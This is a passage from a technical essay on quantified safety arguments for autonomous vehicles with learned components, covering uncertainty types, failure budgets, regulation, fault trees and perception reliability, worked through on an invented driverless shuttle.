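# Quantified safety arguments for autonomous systems with uncertain environments and learned components

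## Safety cases and the uncertainties they must count

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control among the industries that have to produce one. The first international rules for fully driverless systems, which the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026, also require a safety case. The safety case and a safety management system form the core of those rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

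A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. For example, the developer of a driverless shuttle on a fixed route may want to claim that it is acceptably safe at pedestrian crossings. No single test can establish a claim that broad, so the developer divides it into three narrower claims: the sensors detect a person in the path early enough, the brakes then stop the shuttle in the remaining distance, and the list of conditions on the route omits nothing important. The developer divides these claims further until a test report or an analysis addresses each resulting claim directly.

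Engineers draw safety arguments in two main notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), set out in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), shows claims as goals, the reasoning that divides them into smaller claims as strategies, and the evidence as solutions, along with context and assumptions. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has an element for each term in its name, and adds a side claim at each step to justify inferring the larger claim from the smaller ones.

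Paterson and colleagues argue that a safety claim differs from a performance claim because it holds only for a stated system, role and environment. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand might be acceptable on a vehicle moving at walking pace but unacceptable at 50 km/h. Every safety case for a vehicle therefore needs an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the vehicle is designed.

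### A conclusion in words or in figures

In a qualitative safety case, reviewers judge that the developer has found the hazards and dealt with each of them, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A quantified case gives a numerical bound on the risk and a level of confidence in that bound. For example, the bound might be that the shuttle fails to stop for a person in its path at fewer than one in every N crossings.

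Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use two of the standard CAE steps to turn words into figures in their argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components. (A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians.) Concretion replaces a vague property with a precise one, so that "adequately safe" becomes a maximum rate of failing to stop. Calculation then works out that rate from other quantities. Both steps need side claims, which are mostly stated in words, such as that the rate captures what people mean by "safe" or that the formula fits the vehicle.

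A purely numerical safety case is hard to imagine. Burton and Herd (2023) argue in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that statistical evidence about a learned component always depends on qualitative assumptions. They also note that combining the two makes it hard to tell what level of residual risk a given case has argued for. The draft UN rules seem to leave developers a good deal of room on this point. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, stresses that the text prescribes no single bright-line measure of performance.

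Still, developers can do more with a number than with a description such as "very safe". They can compare it with a tolerable rate of harm and divide it among components, and experience on the road can show that it was wrong.

### Five sources of uncertainty

Older safety engineering mostly counts faults, such as a stuck valve, a broken wire or a bug in the code. But a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no fault. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, trace such failures to a lack of knowledge, and want safety engineers to treat uncertainty as a threat alongside faults. Burton and Herd locate uncertainty in the environment, the system's observations of it, and the technical system that interprets those observations. For a vehicle, it helps to be more specific and separate five sources.

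Most of the literature divides uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world that more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data or analysis could reduce it. The two usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind load on a building. The gusts vary regardless of what anyone knows about them, but engineers also have to estimate their statistics from limited records. Both types are present in all five sources.

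| Source | Aleatory part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perception | Sensor noise, glare, a van that happens to hide the person | Error rates from too few tests; conditions absent from the tests |
| Prediction of other road users | The same person at the same kerb sometimes waits and sometimes steps out | A poor model of intentions; few observations of, say, small children |
| The vehicle's own dynamics | Scatter in tyre grip and brake response from one stop to the next | A simplified motion model; unknown load or brake wear |
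| Variability of the environment | Which weather, light and traffic a trip meets | The true frequencies; conditions missing from the list |
| Generalisation of the learned component | Which inputs happen to come up in use | How the network responds to inputs unlike its training data |

An object detector, the usual learned component in perception, first draws boxes around things in the image and then labels each box. Paterson and colleagues describe how this can go wrong for road signs. The first stage can miss a sign or put it in the wrong place, and the second can confuse a 30 sign with a 60. At a pedestrian crossing, a missing box is probably the worst of these errors. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the shuttle should still brake, but if it draws no box, the shuttle has no detected object to brake for.

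The model of the vehicle's own motion can be inaccurate even when the physical laws behind it hold. Gansch and Adee illustrate this with a universe of two planets. Newton's laws predict the orbits exactly if the planets are ideal points, but the point model is no longer accurate if their interiors are uneven. A shuttle's stopping-distance formula becomes inaccurate in much the same way when leaves cover the road or twelve passengers stand at one end.

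The failure probability for generalisation comes from the stream of images, since a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output each time for the same image. It is a measure of how often the shuttle meets an image that the network gets wrong, so it depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs or situations that the system meets in use. Uncertainty about whether the network gets one particular unseen image wrong comes from lack of knowledge. A single high-definition frame consists of over six million values, so nobody will ever check all the possible images. The network's own scores don't remove this uncertainty either. Burton and Herd warn that the probability a classifier attaches to its label need not match the actual chance that the label is correct.

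The five sources of uncertainty can also act together. Fog, for example, changes the environment, weakens the signal that reaches the sensor and may produce images unlike the network's training data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) therefore combines environmental conditions, data uncertainty and model uncertainty in a single Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities). Its test case is the object detector of a self-parking car.

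### Disputes over the sorting

The table's categories are less firm than they look. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing from within structural engineering, made the basic objection in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not, so the category depends partly on the modeller. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point for machine learning, where a model that tracks more hidden variables can reveal structure in what looked like noise. For example, a shuttle planner that has only the base rate of fog, one crossing in a hundred, must treat fog at the next crossing as chance, but a planner with a roadside visibility sensor can measure it.

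This is compatible with keeping the two types, provided that everyone states which model they mean. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) goes further and proves that machine learning's standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that vanishes with more training data, contradicts the usual measure of it, the mutual information between a hidden quantity and the prediction target.

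In Young's counterexample, a single hidden toss of a fair coin determines every label in region B, and the task is to predict one of those labels. All the training data come from region A, where each label is a new coin toss, independent of the hidden one. More examples from region A leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, but a single example from region B removes it. The measure classifies all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but none of it meets the definition, because more data from region A never reduces it. Young concludes that there are three classes: aleatory uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere reduces.

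The construction is deliberately extreme, and Young acknowledges that earlier writers had already made the conceptual point. When even a small share of the training data comes from region B, the textbook behaviour returns, but the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that share. The shuttle developer is in a similar position, because recordings from ordinary service contain very little fog. Another year of recordings in sunshine would barely reduce the error rate in fog.

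In practice, developers often train several networks separately and treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that under some training regimes this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) collects related findings. In one, estimators of aleatory uncertainty flagged unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimators meant for that task. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have used the two terms for several different concepts.

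Sorting uncertainties this way can still be useful in a safety case, but labelling one "epistemic" does not reliably indicate that more testing will help. A developer who uses the label should also state which data would reduce the uncertainty and where those data would come from.

### What the model leaves out

Gansch and Adee add another type, ontological uncertainty, for relevant things that the model does not contain. In their example of a two-planet universe, a third planet arrives and makes an astronomer's predictions wrong, and refining the parameters for the first two planets cannot correct them. They concede that the distinction between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is blurred, and suggest surprise as a rough test for telling them apart.

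Their worked example is a camera whose designers expected only cars and pedestrians. The analysts assume that 60% of objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The classifier returns nothing for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians, and nothing for 70% of the unknown objects. The total probability that the camera returns nothing is therefore about 0.11, of which unknown objects contribute 0.07. (The printed row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9 instead of 1, presumably a slip, so the exact share is unreliable.) The 10% is an assumption, and it is odd to assign a probability to things nobody has thought of. But including a guess at least keeps the question open, whereas omitting the row would set that probability to zero.

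Gansch and Adee group methods for dealing with uncertainty under four headings from the older theory of faults. Prevention avoids uncertainty through a simpler architecture or a narrower operational design domain, such as one that keeps the shuttle in its depot during fog. Removal reduces uncertainty through experiment and analysis during development and through observation in the field afterwards. Tolerance limits the effect of the uncertainty that remains, for example with redundant sensors that have different weaknesses, or with networks that indicate when their outputs are uncertain. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains and how much is still to come, which is needed to decide whether to release the vehicle.

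They would start with prevention, since it makes further measures unnecessary. They expect tolerance to help little against ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only the knowledge they have. They expect more from field observation. The top-level figure in a quantified safety case belongs under forecasting, and the other kinds of measures change its inputs.

### Failure probability and confidence

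People often confuse failure probability with confidence. A failure probability is the chance that a component or system fails in a stated way on one demand, in one encounter or in one hour. Confidence is the probability, or degree of belief, that a claim is true, and that claim may itself be an upper bound on a failure probability. "The detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, with 95% confidence" contains both, and the 95% applies to the bound, not to how often the detector works. (In classical statistics, the 95% is instead how often the method used to set the bound would give a correct one over many repetitions.) A better camera lowers the failure probability, whereas more tests of the same camera, if they go well, raise only the confidence.

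The second number is necessary because tests don't measure the first directly. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on average has about a 37% chance of missing none in 1,000 independent encounters. A test with no misses in 1,000 encounters is therefore weak evidence that the true miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Li and colleagues show the same gap in a calculation. A structure has a strength with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and carries a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, both normally distributed and independent. It fails when the load exceeds the strength. The margin between them has mean 30 and standard deviation √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8, so failure lies about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean and has probability 0.002673. Those four significant digits are justified only if all four parameters are known exactly. If the mean strength is 45 or 55 instead of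 50, the probability becomes about 0.010 or 0.0006. When the parameters are uncertain, the result should be an interval or a distribution of failure probabilities.

The developer can average over that distribution to get one failure probability for a single encounter, but the average is not enough to calculate the risk over many encounters. Suppose one shuttle's failure probability per encounter is either 0 or 0.002, with even odds, while another's is known to be 0.001. The expected number of failures over 1,000 encounters is one for both, yet the chance of at least one failure is about 43% for the first shuttle and 63% for the second. The chances differ because the first shuttle's true failure probability is the same in every encounter, so all its expected failures fall in the case where that probability is 0.002. A whole fleet with the same software would also share the same true value.

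Some doubts are hard to quantify. Bloomfield and colleagues separate the statistical doubt in a claim from the doubt that an assumption behind the statistics is wrong. They record the second kind as defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument might be mistaken. They say that combining the two into one level of confidence is very much a research topic, and that in many situations the outcome is a verdict such as "adequate".

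Burton and Herd use a scale from the economist Sheila Dow to try to identify where uncertainty can no longer be quantified. At level 1, uncertainty is randomness in the world, measured by a variance. At level 2, it is a degree of belief, which a confidence interval may express. Level 3 concerns how complete and relevant the evidence is, which can be expressed only through subjective probabilities or similar tools. At level 4, nobody can assume knowledge of the structure that generates the outcomes, so people must rely on judgement. A developer might do well on levels 1 and 2 by measuring a detector's robustness with a tight confidence interval, but still be unable to show that the test images resemble the route or that this type of robustness prevents collisions.

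Burton and Herd's example for level 4 is the question of what counts as a pedestrian, such as whether the term includes a person in a wheelchair under a rain cape or someone carrying a mattress. No sample size can settle that question. They propose changing the task so that the system detects every obstacle, restricting the environment, and continuing to collect observations after release. The first proposal seems the strongest because it removes the need to define "pedestrian", although someone then has to define "obstacle".

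### The basic sum and the shuttle's figures

In its simplest form, risk is a sum over situations:

**risk = Σ (exposure × failure probability × severity)**

A situation is a combination of conditions, such as rain at night, in which the probability of failure is roughly constant. Exposure is how often the system encounters the situation, and severity is the expected harm if it fails there. The situations must not overlap, or the sum will count the same harm twice.

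*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sets out an acceptance condition using the first two factors. Among inputs in the operational design domain that satisfy the stated assumptions, weighted by their probability, the share for which the system meets its safety guarantees must reach a threshold. The condition does not include severity, but each safety goal can have its own threshold. Burton acknowledges that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving. A less obvious weakness is that a situation missing from the list of inputs adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is.

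The shuttle is the running example for these calculations. All its figures are invented and chosen to be easy to multiply. The shuttle carries a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A pedestrian is in its path at 1 crossing in 100, whatever the weather. A sensor failure counts only if it is a sustained miss, meaning that the sensor fails to detect the pedestrian for so many frames that the shuttle can no longer stop in time. A single missed frame is usually harmless, so Burton wants the requirements on a detector to state how many misclassifications in a row the system can tolerate.

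| Weather | Share of crossings | Camera: sustained-miss probability, given a pedestrian in the path | Lidar: the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fog | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The table lists each probability as if it were known exactly, with no measure of confidence. It also does not show how severe a collision would be, or whether the camera and lidar tend to miss the same person at the same moment.

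## From acceptable risk to a failure budget

The developer needs a limit to judge the shuttle's miss probabilities against. To set this limit, the developer starts with a tolerable rate of collisions for the whole vehicle and divides it among the possible causes. Each cause's share is its failure budget.

### How much risk is tolerable

Regulators in several industries already have principles for deciding how safe is safe enough. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) collects some of them for systems with learned components. "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British law and requires a developer to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would take unreasonable cost and effort. ALARP sets no numerical thresholds itself, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives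 some in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). As a guide, it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies to risks between the two.

Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a new system should not significantly raise the risk of death for the group with the lowest natural death rate, which in rich countries is older children. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. It allows a single technical system a twentieth of this, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year, because a person may be exposed to many such systems. MEM therefore provides a limit even for a technology with no accident record. But this limit is per person per year, and the shuttle developer needs a limit per crossing, which can't be calculated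 without knowing how often the same person encounters the shuttle.

French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, a principle that Dong and colleagues call "globally at least equivalent" (GALE). American regulators apply a similar test to new medical devices. In both cases, the maximum acceptable accident rate is that of the existing system. This limit can't be set if there is no comparable system or nobody has recorded its accidents.

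For driverless vehicles, the usual principle is a positive risk balance, which means that the vehicles cause less harm than human drivers would. The difficulty is deciding which human drivers to compare them with. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three options from the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Crash statistics most directly give a rate for the average driver, but that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A competent and careful driver is a higher standard, but the government's 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of one.

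Developers must also choose how safe the system should be compared with human drivers. Dong and colleagues cite studies whose targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. A fleet that protects its passengers better but hits more pedestrians might still meet a target for total risk. Under the draft British principles, developers should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

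A positive risk balance is also hard to demonstrate before release, when there is little data on actual harm. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, propose basing the release decision on a "positive trust balance" instead. This combines validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture to support an expectation of low risk. They also warn developers not to set low initial goals in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. Their approach seems realistic about what a developer can know at release, but it still needs a target to compare the feedback with.

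### Which rules ask for a number

Most current rules for road vehicles let the developer choose the target. ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, assigns each safety goal an integrity level from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The level determines which development methods engineers should use, but the standard sets no failure rate for software.

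ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault. It requires acceptance criteria, which define when the remaining risk is reasonable, and validation targets, the values a developer uses to argue that the vehicle meets those criteria. A validation target might be a distance driven without a certain kind of incident. Wagner and Carlan note that acceptance criteria may be quantitative or qualitative. One of the standard's examples is a maximum number of incidents per hour, but what counts as unreasonable risk depends on the organisation's risk appetite.

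Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers derive requirements for a learned component from the vehicle's safety requirements. The specification sets no general error rate that every detector must meet. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, also sets no maximum acceptable risk. Wagner and Carlan describe it as a set of best practices with "have you considered this?" prompts. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, but the developer must choose the thresholds.

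The UN rules of June 2026 consist of a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the UN Regulation as No. 185. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life. They must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

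Under the regulation, as quoted in *Automated vehicles*, driverless systems should be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". A proposed amendment to the guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept, without presuming that any one approach is better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard using different numbers, or one could meet it without using a number. The British consultation expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will then bind every contracting country that has not objected or opted out.

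Britain considered a numerical safety requirement for automated vehicles and decided against it. Some people who responded to the government had suggested requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance on a par with the safest few per cent of drivers. *Automated vehicles* gives several reasons for rejecting such a requirement. Trials in Britain are too small for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. Benchmarks vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive after the vehicles are on the road, too late for the minister who must decide whether to authorise them.

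The draft instead contains ten principles about behaviour, such as detecting hazards proactively and adapting to the weather. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That inference is weak for rare failures, because a shuttle that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 would probably make no mistakes during an authorisation test. The government has set a numerical target for all roads, 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured by 2035, and the law requires it to assess the self-driving fleet every year. The British system therefore uses measured outcomes mainly after deployment. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

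The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is working on performance standards for autonomous vehicles but has not yet produced any. On 30 July 2026 it announced ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia. The law firm Hunton (2026) reports that ASCEND will gather data for the first such standards, and that the eventual aim is a single national standard. On the same day, NHTSA exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight existing standards. These cover equipment such as wipers, lamps and brakes, so neither the standards nor the exemption limits how often a vehicle may fail to detect a person. NHTSA had also written to developers on 8 July about driverless vehicles obstructing emergency services, but the letter did not define a performance standard, according to the legal news service Mondaq (2026).

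Aviation has firmer top-level numbers. European and American guidance for large aeroplanes limits the rate of a catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion flight hours. In its machine-learning guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) places learned components within that existing safety assessment system and asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises. EASA doesn't give one error rate for all models, because the tolerable rate depends on what the component does in the aircraft.

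As of late 2026, then, a shuttle developer who wants a numerical target has to choose it and defend the choice.

### From hazards to a fault tree

Even with a well-justified target for the whole vehicle, the developer still doesn't know how good the detector must be. Dong and colleagues give a procedure for working this out and apply it to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects assets such as pipelines and power cables, then docks by itself.

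They begin with the properties people want from the mission. The vehicle should recognise every asset on its list, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from the assets and dock safely. A team of specialists then carries out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. The team applies guide words to each part of the system to prompt ideas about how it could deviate from the design.

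For example, data flows from the object detector to the software that avoids obstacles and plans the path. The guide words for this flow include "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". For "wrong value", the team identifies misclassification as a cause and lists erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision and a failed inspection as possible consequences. The mitigations include acoustic guidance and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. A mitigation may create new properties to protect, so the team repeats the study until it finds no new ones.

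The resulting table cannot be used directly in a calculation because one deviation can have several causes and consequences, so the analysts write out event chains. In one chain, the classifier mislabels an asset, the error passes through the planning and control software, and the vehicle comes too close to the asset.

The chains then become branches of a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to produce a system failure. The final event in a chain becomes the top event of the tree, and the initial causes, subdivided further if necessary, become basic events. Logic gates connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, so the probabilities of rare inputs roughly add. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

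Engineers can use the tree in either direction. If they know the probabilities of the basic events, they can calculate that of the top event. If they have a limit for the top event, they can divide it among the basic events, though many combinations of component limits give the same total. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different values and checking how sensitive the result is, until the engineers find a combination they can achieve. The classifier's share becomes its reliability requirement. If the classifier doesn't meet that requirement, the developers can retrain it, or improve other components and allocate the risk again.

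Dong and colleagues do not set a target for the top event in their underwater vehicle case study. They would like to base one on the average performance of the human divers and remote operators who otherwise do the inspections, much as civil aviation based its targets on historical accident rates. But data on that performance are lacking, so they urge manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting them. The case study therefore has a fault tree and a way of measuring the classifier, but no agreed total to allocate between the branches. Any principle based on comparison has this weakness when data are missing, which will probably be common in new uses of autonomy.

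### From a crash rate to single frames

A basic event such as "the detector misses the car ahead" also obscures the difference in scale between detector errors and crashes. A detector produces an output for every frame, and a crash usually takes many bad frames. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) identifies this gap in the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. One sample claim is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another is that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but the template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

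Salay and colleagues fill the gap with a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Each claim is an upper bound on a probability, and each step between claims is a mathematical deduction, so if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true. Generalising from samples is needed only at the bottom, where test results support the claims. The top claim puts an upper bound on the probability that a perception component causes a crash, assuming everything else in the vehicle works as designed.

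The template first divides this limit among hazardous misperception patterns. A pattern consists of a driving scenario and the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it, such as losing sight of an oncoming car just before a left turn. The patterns must not overlap, so their limits simply add up. A residual covers everything that the patterns omit. The limit for each pattern is then a product:

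**pattern limit = exposure to the scenario × misperception rate in it × crash rate given the misperception**

The misperception rate is itself a weighted sum over conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding. A final formula, the linking expression, connects the error rate in single frames to the probability of a dangerous sequence. A developer can use these formulas to turn a risk target into a requirement on the detector, or test results into a bound on the crash rate. Retraining the detector changes only the claims about single frames, and the developer can recalculate the rest automatically.

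The worked example is a lidar detector that runs at ten frames a second in a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Calculations and simulation show that, in the worst case, an interruption of braking is dangerous if it lasts just 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracking software keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a dangerous sequence needs at least 14 misses. The whole approach lasts at most 55 frames.

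| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate (99% interval) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the shares gives about 1 in 10,000 per approach. The example assumes one such approach every 500 metres, and the car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends an approach. Salay and colleagues conservatively assume that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash. The resulting limit for this pattern is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

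That figure sounds reassuring only because it is per frame. One crash in 10,000 approaches, with an approach every 500 metres, is one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The figure is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower, but the bound would be useless as a safety claim. Failure budgets should therefore be compared only after checking their units.

Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the total, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them. This is because the sample of crowded scenes is small. If the true miss rate in crowded scenes were the measured 4.5%, the probability of 14 misses would be about 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 500. More test frames might therefore lower the bound a great deal without changing the detector. However, the measured rate comes from only three misses in 67 frames, too few for the normal approximation behind the 11% bound. An exact binomial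 calculation gives a bound of about 15%, which would raise the crowded-scene probability more than tenfold.

The assumption that misses in different frames are independent matters even more. Salay and colleagues admit that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every frame. In the extreme case, the detector always sees some cars and never sees others, so the chance of a dangerous sequence is the share of cars it never sees. With the same upper bounds of 6.7% and 11%, the limit for the pattern rises about 700-fold. The deductive steps correctly propagate the numbers up the argument, but they can't correct a linking expression that doesn't fit the detector.

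The residual is uncertain too. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. They acknowledge that this works only if driverless vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers. In their example, they leave the residual as an unspecified term.

### The shuttle's budget

Suppose the shuttle developer sets the target at 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions with pedestrians per crossing, or one in five million. The developer gives half of this to missed detection, a quarter to wrong prediction (for example, the shuttle sees a person at the kerb and wrongly expects them to wait), and a quarter to insufficient braking. Any one of the three can cause a collision, so an OR gate combines them and their limits add up to the target.

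These are limits per crossing, but a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path at only 1 crossing in 100. Dividing by 0.01 gives the limits that apply when somebody is there:

| Cause of the collision | Limit per crossing | Limit given a pedestrian in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Wrong prediction | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Insufficient braking | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
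| Total | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The right-hand column depends on the 1-in-100 figure. The same target would make every conditional limit five times stricter beside a school, where somebody might be in the path at 1 crossing in 20. The developer therefore needs evidence about pedestrians on the route as well as about the shuttle.

The budget also reserves nothing for causes other than these three. If a software crash or a locked wheel could also cause a collision, the developer must either reduce the three causes' shares to make room for it or argue that the extra risk is negligible. Reserving a tenth of the total for other causes might be wiser, although nobody could prove that a tenth is enough.

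Whether the target is tolerable depends on the principle applied. At that target, a shuttle making 100,000 crossings a year would hit someone about once in 50 years, and a fleet of 50 such shuttles about once a year. Under GALE or a positive risk balance, the developer would compare this rate with the record of human drivers at similar crossings.

To apply ALARP or MEM, the developer needs the risk to an individual. If a commuter is in the shuttle's path 100 times a year, and 1 collision in 100 is fatal at the shuttle's low speed, the commuter's yearly risk of death is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 50,000. This is within the British range where the developer must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but it is twice the MEM limit of 1 in 100,000. The same target can pass under one principle and fail under another, and an average over all crossings does not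 show how much of the risk falls on the people who use the crossing most.

The limit for missed detection is already hard to meet. It applies to the average over all weather, but even in clear weather the camera's probability of a sustained miss is 0.0001, ten times the limit.

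## How often a learned classifier fails in use

The shuttle's miss probabilities are made up. The developer of a real shuttle would have to estimate them, probably starting from the detector's test error, which is the share of labelled images outside the training data that the network gets wrong. Test error is easy to obtain, but people can easily mistake it for the probability of failure in use.

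### What a test error leaves out

A test error estimates the failure probability in use only if the test images follow the operational profile, as *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) makes explicit. Developers often have good reason to depart from the profile. To get a network that performs well on every class, they collect similar numbers of examples of each, even if some classes are rare on the road. If the shuttle's test set had equal numbers of encounters in clear weather, rain and fog, the camera would miss about 3.4% of pedestrians, nearly 30 times the rate for the weather on its route. A test set recorded entirely in sunshine would underestimate the rate.

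The same problem affects language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user would see about 9% wrong answers if all their questions resembled the first set, and about 45% if they all resembled the second. When the evaluators changed only the assumed mix of the two sets, the reliability they inferred changed substantially. Their mixes were illustrative, since nobody had measured what users actually ask.

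A test error also depends on the exact images in the test set, because a network may label an image correctly but mislabel a copy with slightly different pixels, known as an adversarial example. Dong and colleagues took a single picture from CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. This revealed a difference between two networks that testing only the original picture would have missed. A normally trained network mislabelled about 42% of the resulting images, while the estimated proportion for a network trained on deliberately perturbed images was about 2 × 10⁻²².

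### The probability of misclassification per random input

Dong and colleagues propose a reliability model that takes both the operational profile and these small changes into account. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input:

**λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx**

The integral runs over every possible input x. I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in the operational profile. λ is therefore the long-run share of inputs that the classifier would mislabel if they were drawn independently from the profile. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines failure probability the same way for discrete inputs, with a sum in place of the integral. The paper treats a careful description of the input distribution as a key requirement when defining the operational design domain.

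In their safety argument, Dong and colleagues count only misclassifications that matter for safety. They use only one input per object, the frame in which it first comes into view, because consecutive frames of the same object are too alike to count as independent draws. λ therefore differs from the shuttle's sustained-miss probability, since a network can mislabel a pedestrian in the first frame and label them correctly in the next. λ also excludes misplaced bounding boxes, late detection and tracking errors, and Dong and colleagues leave the arguments for these undeveloped.

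Nobody can evaluate the integral directly, so the model divides the input space into small cells and replaces the integral with a sum:

**λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ**

Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier mislabels. To measure λᵢ, the analysts need to know the true label throughout the cell. They rely on an earlier finding that, in image datasets, any two images with different true labels are at least 2r apart. In the datasets studied, r was three to seven times the size of the perturbations that robustness researchers commonly use. If a cell is smaller than r, one labelled image should give the true label for the whole cell.

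A classifier can be consistent within a cell and still be unreliable. Dong and colleagues point out, for example, that a classifier answering "dog" to everything is perfectly robust.

### Four steps on a unit square

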